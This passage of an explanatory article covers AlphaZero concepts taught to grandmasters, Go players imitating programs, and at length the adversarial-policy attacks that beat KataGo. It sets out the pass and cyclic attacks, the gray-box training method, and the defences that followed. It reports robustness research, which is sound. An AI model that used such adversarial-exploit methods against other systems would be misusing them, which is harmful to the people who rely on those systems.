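$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

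Here **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line, **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> holds those after t moves of a worse line, and T is the length of the lines. Under this condition, the concept must be at least as strong all along the preferred line as along the worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in **v**, subject to this condition, pushes most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple. A list of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum margin or some other rule to exclude it. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the preferred line with other worse lines that branch off a move or two later helps exclude accidental solutions.

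Many of the resulting concepts are already known to players or apply to only one position. The teachability filter therefore tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It trains to match the finished program's move probabilities on examples of the concept, which are positions where **v** meets the condition above. Schut and colleagues then count how often the student chooses the same move as the finished program on examples it has not seen.

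For comparison, another copy of the student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the reported cases, the copy that studied the concept improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level on that concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through the network. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857, a hint that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human ones. For each concept, they then rebuilt **v** as accurately as possible from k directions found in the human games, and again from k directions found in AlphaZero's:

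$$\text{novelty} = \text{error with human directions} - \text{error with AlphaZero's directions}$$

A concept counted as "novel" only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did, for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. A grandmaster might still recognise a concept that passed.

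### Four grandmasters

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, most of them different from the other players' concepts.

Before the teaching, the players attempted four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated, but with no verbal explanation or name for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the teaching. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

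The published scores are anonymous. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the counts.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For player 4 the journal article prints a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.)

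### A puzzle: 9.Bg5 or 9.Be3

In one of the puzzles, White is about to make the ninth move of the game. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which brings the bishop out towards the centre, as any textbook would recommend. AlphaZero's move is 9.Bg5, further along the same diagonal. If Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop goes back to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it. Each side has spent one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7.

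That difference decides the outcome of one possible continuation. Once White's bishop is back on e3, Black castles, which puts the king near the weakened pawn. After an exchange of knights on d4, White's queen captures a pawn there on move 12. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, opening the diagonal for the bishop behind it to attack the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4). Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White ends up with a knight, a bishop and a pawn for the queen, about 7 points for 9, and keeps bringing out pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

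The queen sacrifice is only one possibility. In the main line that AlphaZero calculated, Black exchanges knights on f3 instead, and White keeps the queen and a slight advantage. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster pointed out a simpler benefit, that White can later advance a pawn to g5 to attack the pawn on h6.

This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards, but it is unclear what the player learned. One puzzle for the concept involves using a bishop to provoke a weak pawn move, a familiar idea in human chess. Another depends on a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

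Teaching also failed in some cases. One concept involved valuing space above material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in a puzzle for this concept. After it, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move in a new puzzle because the opponent could reply with a rook move. According to AlphaZero's calculations, that reply only misplaced the rook.

### How much the chess study shows

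Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show more than that. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The researchers report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant. A cruder check that counts only rises and falls is less conclusive. If the two were equally likely, the ten concepts whose scores changed would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about one time in nine.

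The student networks had a control, a copy trained on random positions, but the study describes no equivalent group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then took the same final test. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from a general lesson, such as to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider top players less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. Differences in difficulty between the puzzles may also have affected the results.

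The scores may also understate what the players learned. In their written comments after the teaching, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another one, according to Schut and colleagues' preprint. The test measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it can't show whether anyone went on to win more games.

### Copying the programs, and the complaint that everyone plays alike

Go professionals now do every day roughly what the four grandmasters did for the study. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, a 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), reports that the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, spends more than ten hours a day with programs. His moves match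 their suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. The blog Live in the Future attributes these percentages to the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is Korean for Go). They aren't comparable with the 40% in the study of professional moves since 1950, because that study covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

A very strong player would agree with a strong program more often than a weaker one would, even without studying it, so Shin Jin-seo's high rate of agreement doesn't show that copying made him the best. He also won a handicap series against KataGo in July 2026, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

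Some players dislike what this training has done to the game. According to a February 2026 feature in *MIT Technology Review*, relayed by Fanatical Futurist (2026), professionals can hardly compete without programs and try to reproduce the programs' moves even when they don't understand the reasons for them. Some say that Go has lost its creativity, while others still see room for invention. Opening sequences have converged across the profession, according to AI Productivity's summary of the same feature, *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* complains that engines are poor partners for reviewing a game, partly because they can't talk about it.

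Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured how varied openings have been in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He looked mainly at the first two moves and calculated the effective number of openings,

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of games that begin with opening i. If all openings are equally common, D equals their number, and it falls towards 1 as one of them takes over. The whole collection contains 256 different two-move openings, but most are so rare that D is only about 11.

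By this measure, openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Variety rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace has since returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings has appeared. Beheim links the decline in variety before 2012 to a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones.

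This is good evidence that the programs did not make the first two moves more uniform, but the complaint could still be right about the moves that follow. Beheim's diagrams of the first seven moves show that one popular family of openings, in which the players start in neighbouring corners four lines from each edge, had many variations in the internet years and fewer after 2016. But Shin and colleagues found that games left known sequences earlier after AlphaGo, the opposite of what uniform play would produce. Their data stop in 2021, so they can't rule out a more recent convergence.

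Copying a program can also narrow a person's play without improving it. McGrath and colleagues compared four separate training runs of AlphaZero on the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening in which many experts consider two of Black's third moves equally good. By the end of training, each run gave one of these moves between 86% and 93% of the policy probability, but the runs were split two and two on which move it was. Someone who copied a single run would have given up a good move because of chance differences in training.

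### Skills and tricks

Professionals who studied the programs improved their scores in positions that nobody had seen before. This is evidence that the programs' strange moves are not just noise, because studying moves with no pattern would not help in a new position. But a pattern that people can learn isn't necessarily good play. People have also learned the cyclic attack, whose pattern carries over from one game to the next. It defeats KataGo, but a human amateur can counter it, so it is useful only against one kind of opponent.

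The ideas that professionals have adopted from programs have had a broader test. Both players in a top-level game now know these ideas, and each has a strong reason to look for a refutation, so an unsound idea is unlikely to last if a person can find its flaw. It could last much longer if programs share the flaw and people have not noticed it, especially now that professionals check their analysis with those programs.

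## How does a weak opponent beat a superhuman Go program?

KataGo's most serious known weakness went unexploited for about three years, while many professionals and amateurs used the program to practise and analyse their games. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness either when they started. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, then studied its games to learn how it won.

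### An idea from simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by self-play. The researchers froze the runner so it could no longer learn, then trained a new blocker against it. The frozen program is called the *victim*, and the program trained only to beat it is called the *adversary*.

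The new blocker trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had, yet it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner responded with bad moves. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning because seeing its posture disrupted the runner's network, not because it physically got in the way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games, so an unusual posture alone was not enough.

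Freezing the victim makes the adversary's problem much easier. Let T(s, a, b) describe how the game continues from state s when the adversary does a and the victim does b. If the victim follows a fixed policy π, the adversary faces

$$T'(s, a) = T(s, a, b), \quad b \sim \pi(s)$$

where the second part means that the victim's action comes from its policy in state s. Nothing here depends on an opponent that learns. The victim's habits have become part of the environment, like friction, and the adversary can discover them by trial and error.

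The robots were not superhuman at anything, and there was reason to expect KataGo to be harder to beat. It had trained on more than 50 million games in which both sides were trying to win, so any simple trick should have come up during training and worked only until the network learned to counter it.

### What the attacker could do

The victim was a fixed copy of the strongest KataGo network of 2022. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Between moves it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it could not see the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues call this *gray-box* access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it.

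The attacker's greatest advantage was probably that KataGo could not adapt. A person who lost to a strange plan would look out for it in the next game, but the adversary could try the same plan against KataGo thousands of times.

Wang and colleagues tracked the attacker's computing power as well as its win rate. An attacker with unlimited computing power could train a better Go program than KataGo and beat it by playing well, which would reveal no particular weakness.

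### How the adversary learned

The adversary began as a small network with random parameters, needing about 2% as much computation per position as KataGo's network. Its training loop was close to KataGo's, except that it played against the frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own turns because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The search also had to change. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary used its own networks for its own moves and drew the replies from KataGo's policy network. This matters most for plans that only work if the opponent makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trap fails if the victim replies at one particular point and wins otherwise. A search that expects the best reply will value the trap at about 0.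 If KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search will value it at

$$V(\text{trap}) = \sum_r p(r)\,V(r) = 0.02 \times 0 + 0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$$

where p(r) is the probability that KataGo's policy network gives to reply r, and V(r) is the adversary's chance of winning after it. AlphaGo's desperate moves in game 4 against Lee Sedol were a gamble of this kind, but the adversary could check in advance which replies its opponent was likely to miss.

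These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search, but they underestimate it when it searches. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn in the adversary's tree, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that would take about 2.5 million evaluations per move, so most of the experiments used the faster version.

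An adversary trained only against the strongest version of KataGo would lose every game and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions, which were available because KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training. Once the adversary was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who will own each point of the board, also let the adversary learn something from games it lost.

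### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary fenced off one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

The adversary won these games because of how Tromp–Taylor rules count empty points. An empty region belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Stones inside provably safe enemy territory come off the board before counting, but KataGo passed before its territory was provably safe.

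Suppose Black holds a corner worth 60 points and has 10 hopeless stones elsewhere, while White has 50 stones on the board and the remaining 241 points form one empty region around them. Human players would remove the hopeless stones and give White 301 points. Under the computer rules, the 241 empty points count for nobody, because the region touches stones of both colours. Black wins with 70 points to White's 56.5, which includes a komi of 6.5.

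In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average. One more pass ended the game, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

Many Go players thought this was a technicality. In the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, some pointed out that KataGo would have won every example game under the rules people use, and argued that it had behaved as its users would want. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules as the adversary. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. Another commenter answered that even when a program trains under a rule, positions where the rule matters can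 still be rare in its training, which is probably what happened here.

KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by, so the defeats are real. But the attack worked only when KataGo hardly looked ahead. According to *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the AI safety organisation where several of the researchers worked, it worked up to around 8 visits a move. At that setting the adversary won 88% of its games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% with the version that used less compute. At 16 visits even the exact version won only 8%. People normally run KataGo with far more search, so the pass attack shows a weakness in the network but is little evidence about the whole program.

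### The patch

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside its own completely safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, so the patch had weakened it only slightly.

The patch created a new weakness. In a position called a *seki*, two groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first gets captured, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo was forbidden to pass, so it eventually had to play there and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, but it lost to the original KataGo, which could pass. Any later attack on the patched program therefore had to be tested against the original as well.

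### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, going through eleven networks of increasing strength. After the last network, they gradually raised KataGo's search from 1 visit a move to 131,072. This adversary won by capturing a *cyclic group*, a connected group of stones forming a large ring.

A ring of stones usually forms around a small enemy group, and the ring is usually safe. If the stones inside are dead, the ring's owner can capture them and use the space for eyes. The ring is in danger only if the opponent also surrounds it from the outside and the stones inside can survive long enough. Then it is an ordinary race to capture, and a human player would count the liberties.

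One of the games shows how this works in practice. KataGo had Black, the pass patch and 1,600 visits a move.

1. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also have preferred Black.
2. At move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board which, by normal standards, was dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines and let KataGo have the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves there, since it was already strong in that area.
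3. From move 74 the adversary began to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounded the black stones in the top left, which had joined up into a ring around them.
4. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and would have won easily. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. At move 189 the adversary closed the last way out.
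5. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could no longer recover.

In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. By then the capture has usually been unavoidable for several moves. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less extreme.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by an earlier method. It let KataGo build a huge group with very few liberties, often not a ring, and surrounded it with single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo would then fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary would capture the connected group. This worked against KataGo without search but hardly ever at 4,096 visits, because the capture followed so soon after the mistake that even a modest search could find it. Rings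 became the usual method at about 270 million steps. The adversary learned to set the trap far enough ahead to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only towards 500 million steps.

One very early KataGo network became harder to beat during this time. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. It probably didn't recognise the danger any better than later networks did.

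### How often it wins

The table gives the results for the finished adversary, which used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 41 (82%) |
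| 10 million | No | 50 | 36 (72%) |

The adversary did at least as well without the patch as with it, so it can't have been relying on a weakness that the patch introduced. The last two rows are less certain. With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also searched 1,024 lines in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time, which made it somewhat weaker than the number of visits suggests. It was still far stronger than any human at these settings, but it lost most of the games.

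The results were rarely close. In the games at 4,096 visits on FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* page, the adversary won by 47.5 to 133.5 points, except for two games that it lost by 155.5 and 231.5. It gave away most of the board to set up one capture. When Wang and colleagues examined ten games it lost, they found a ring or a near-ring in all of them. In six, KataGo broke out or captured some of the surrounding stones. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't, sometimes because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended for another move.

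More search helps KataGo, but the adversary partly made up for it by setting longer traps. In 25 of an earlier adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the finished adversary's wins at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Part of this difference may be due to selection, because with more search KataGo would have escaped the shorter traps, and those games would not be among the wins. Wang and colleagues also returned to KataGo's last chance in five games it had lost at 1 million visits a move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

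Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of the adversary's computation went to running KataGo with a lot of search near the end of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

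These figures are for the 2022 version of KataGo. That December, its developers began training it on positions with rings, and later networks lost far fewer games to this particular adversary.

### Amateurs beat the adversary

The adversaries can beat KataGo, but they are weak enough at Go to lose to a novice. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice himself, played two games against each adversary and won all four. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary, and by more than 250 points in both games against the pass adversary.

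The public could also play the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 *kyu*, roughly the level of someone who has learned the basics (kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve). Yet the same program was beating a version of KataGo that no professional could expect to beat in an even game. Results like these, in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, are called non-transitive.

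The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's network even when those opponents were human. With a better model of its opponents, it might have won a few more games. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have mattered much, since the adversary also did poorly against some earlier versions of KataGo. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and searching further ahead did not make it stronger.

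### Other programs

The next test was whether other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary played Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo at 80,000. It still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These samples are small, so the true win rates could be about 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%. But a handful of wins is strong evidence of a shared weakness, because a 17-kyu player would normally have practically no chance against either program, and even the best professionals almost never win. In two of the wins over Leela Zero, the adversary ended up owning every point on the board, according to the margins on FAR AI's *Transfer*. Wang and colleagues had turned off resignation, so Leela Zero probably kept playing long after the games were lost.

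A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, who describes himself as an experienced Go player, suggests that the adversary didn't beat other programs more often because it had memorised particular sequences that get KataGo to form a ring. Other programs reply to those sequences differently. If so, the win rates of 6.1% and 3.5% measure how well the sequences carry over, and the programs may be much more vulnerable to someone who can adapt the plan during the game.

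Separately, at about the same time, Finbarr Timbers and others trained a similar adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero's strength was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly above that of the best human, so the result is weaker evidence about superhuman play. It does show that a trained adversary can beat at least one program of this type besides KataGo.

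### People can do it too

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then tried the plan himself, without computer help while he played. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the project. It was the strongest program available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096.

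In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move, so its mistake was failing to protect the ring later. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

He then gave JBXKata005 a handicap of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. In the nine-stone game, the program surrounded his inner group from the start. At move 141 his encirclement still had several holes, and the program could have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned at move 227 after losing the group. Because the handicap was so large, this game is probably the clearest example of how badly the program misjudged the ring.

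Pelrine had no access to the program's network and only a few games to adapt to it. His plan can't depend on one exact arrangement of stones, because he could learn it from game records and use it against several programs. Many attacks on image-recognition networks, by contrast, depend on an exact pattern of pixels.

News reports correctly called Pelrine an amateur, but the word can be misleading. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur rank, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his strength to that of an international master in chess. According to the same post, its readers probably couldn't beat the programs themselves. Pelrine, however, told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" and that an intermediate player could use it (quoted in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over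 AI*, 2023).

The hard part seems to be keeping the rest of the game close enough for the capture to decide it. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a forum thread from soon after the cyclic attack became public, players worked out the idea from the adversary's games. One of them got a KataGo program to give up a large group almost at once, but he was so far behind elsewhere that he still lost. Another player later reported beating a KataGo program that used 50 visits a move. With the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, KataGo would play at about the level of a top professional at that setting.

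## Why do the programs miss what an amateur sees, and can training fix it?

A person checking whether a ring of stones is in danger follows it around by eye, counts the empty points next to it (its liberties), and stops on getting back to the start. David Wu, KataGo's author, thinks KataGo's network has learned a way of counting that has no such stopping point. Wang and colleagues report his hypothesis that information about liberties travels around the ring inside the network with nothing to mark where it has already been, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe, however few liberties it has.

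If Wu is right, a different network design or training on enough rings might prevent the mistake, and researchers have tried both.

### Counting along a chain and around a ring

The KataGo networks in these experiments are *convolutional*. Each layer of such a network computes new numbers for every point of the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information moves one point at a time, so a fact about one end of a long group needs many layers to reach the other end. (KataGo's network also computes some averages over the whole board, but an average doesn't easily show which stones connect to which.)

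Wu suggests that training could easily settle on a simple method under these limits. A running total passes from stone to stone along the group, and each stone adds its own liberties to it. The estimate of the group's liberties at stone *i* is then

$$T_i = A_i + \ell_i + B_i$$

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> are the totals that have arrived from its two sides.

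A straight chain of four stones in the open has 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 liberties, because each end stone touches three and each middle stone touches two. The third stone receives 3 + 2 = 5 from its left and 3 from its right, which with its own 2 makes 10. The first stone receives nothing from its left and 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 from its right, which with its own 3 also makes 10. After three steps every stone has the correct total, and it stays correct because the messages stop at the ends of the chain.

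A ring has no ends, so messages passed from stone to stone can count the same liberties more than once. Suppose a ring of 16 stones has only five liberties left, each next to just one of its stones. After 15 steps, a stone with no liberties of its own has received a count of 5 from the left and the same 5 from the right, so the estimate is 10. After 31 steps, the messages have gone around almost twice, the count from each side is 10, and the estimate is 20. If this ring is in a race to capture a group with seven liberties, it is losing, but a count of 10 or 20 makes it look comfortably ahead.

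The real network may not count this crudely, but it has enough layers to do so. The one that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for messages to travel twice around a ring this size. To count a ring's liberties correctly, the messages would have to carry a record of which liberties they already included, and that is harder to learn. Wu expects no trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such shapes are extremely common.

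KataGo's input already marks groups that have one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't need to count those. Miscounting liberties could still explain why KataGo ignores the danger early on, when the ring has plenty of them, but it explains less well why KataGo's estimate often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. Miscounting eyes may be part of the answer. A group with only two liberties is safe if both are eyes, and a network that added up eyes by passing messages would also count them twice. When Wu later made training positions by hand, he varied the number of eyes as well as the number of liberties.

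### Why ordinary training did not correct the mistake

Wu's explanation also depends on large rings being rare. He estimates that a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons arises naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. A network that counts correctly everywhere except around large rings is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games. A more complicated method would use some of the network's capacity and improve its predictions very little.

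KataGo trained on more than 50 million games, so even if only one game in 2,000 contained a ring, its training would have included about 25,000 examples, while a person needs only one or two to learn the pattern. The rarity of rings explains the mistake only if the network learns very slowly from them, or if what it learns from one ring helps little with the next.

Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason, even if he has the details wrong. He also noted that after KataGo's training added more rings, by starting a few tenths of a percent of games from such positions, the network's evaluations of many of them changed dramatically within two months. That suggests rings had been much rarer in its training before.

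### Cutting the ring

The most direct evidence comes from pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues made to differ by only one or two stones, so that the ring is complete in one and broken in the other. In a pair they constructed by hand, the change doesn't affect the score, the best next move, or any group's liberties or status. In a pair from a real game, switching the colour of one stone changes the score by at most one point. A person would judge the two positions in each pair alike, but many KataGo networks evaluate them very differently.

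Wu made similar edits and got the same result. He also answered the objection that KataGo solves other problems in which a group shares liberties with enemy stones inside it. KataGo does solve them, and it even judges positions correctly when one group almost encloses another. It begins to misjudge them when the enclosing group links back to itself, regardless of whether most of the liberties are inside or outside.

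Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations for the two positions of each pair, layer by layer. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 *channels* (a channel holds one number for every point of the board) differed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one ring position to both the attacked network and a later version that had trained on rings. These channels also differed, more faintly, for a ring that was in no danger. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken before the change, they showed nothing unusual.

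The mistake probably begins before layer 26. Measured over whole layers, the two versions of the network differ little up to about layer 11, then gradually differ more, markedly so around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. The channels at layer 26 may therefore only be passing on an earlier error. The comparison also rests on just four pairs of positions. Together with the edited positions, it is strong evidence that the ring itself triggers the misjudgement, but much weaker evidence that the network miscounts liberties, because nobody has found a running total of them in the activations.

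### Weaknesses that programmers fixed one at a time

Wang and colleagues, with Wu's help, list several earlier blind spots in Go programs. The best known is the *ladder*, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player keeps extending a threatened group by a single stone, the other keeps renewing the threat, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. The group dies if it runs into the edge, but if it reaches a friendly stone first, it escapes and usually leaves the attacker's position badly damaged. The outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away, and programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits.

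Wu solved this by writing a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network as part of its input. The input also marks groups with few liberties, because programs sometimes overlooked that a very large group was about to be captured. He also trained the network on many variations of the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening that requires several unnatural moves.

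These repairs work, but somebody has to know about the weakness first, and nobody knew an opponent could exploit rings game after game until the adversary did it.

### Three ways to define robustness

Even an excellent Go program will lose some games, so it isn't obvious when one counts as repaired. Tseng and colleagues, who tested three defences against the cyclic attack, propose three definitions of "repaired".

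A program is *human-robust* if a person could not rescue it from its mistakes. The test imagines an observer who knows everything about the game and can, at any point, hand a few decisions to a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know how the game will turn out. The program fails if there are moments when that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the program. The result must be intentional because some beginners block the cyclic attack by accident, when they rush to capture stones that are already dead. They would lose that protection as soon as they learned that the captures were unnecessary.

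*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program π,

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\, C(\alpha) : \Pr(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p \,\}$$

where C(α) is the computation needed to train an adversary α, and α may use no more computation per move than π does. With p = 0.5, this is the cost of an adversary that wins at least half its games. An experiment can only put a ceiling on it, because a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has found. Even a perfect player would have a ceiling of this kind, since anyone could train a second copy at the same cost and win half the games against the first. For this reason Tseng and colleagues usually give the cost of an attack as a share of what it cost to train the victim.

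*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more, compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A program isn't robust in this sense if it needs much more extra search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy.

### Training on attack positions

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began with a cyclic attack already under way. He chose the positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions of them. Players on the internet found other kinds of ring. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

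By May 2023 this had almost eliminated the original attack. The adversary that had won nearly every game against the 2022 network won 118 of 2,000 against the new one when the new one played without search, and none of 50 at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 1,155 more processor-days, and it won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of a corner. The retrained adversary's win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%, so it had switched to a variant of its plan that suited the new opponent.

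Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo again as its training continued. The December 2023 network had received over three times as much of this special training as the one from May. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. This adversary built almost exactly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because the training had made most other shapes ineffective. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2024 network.

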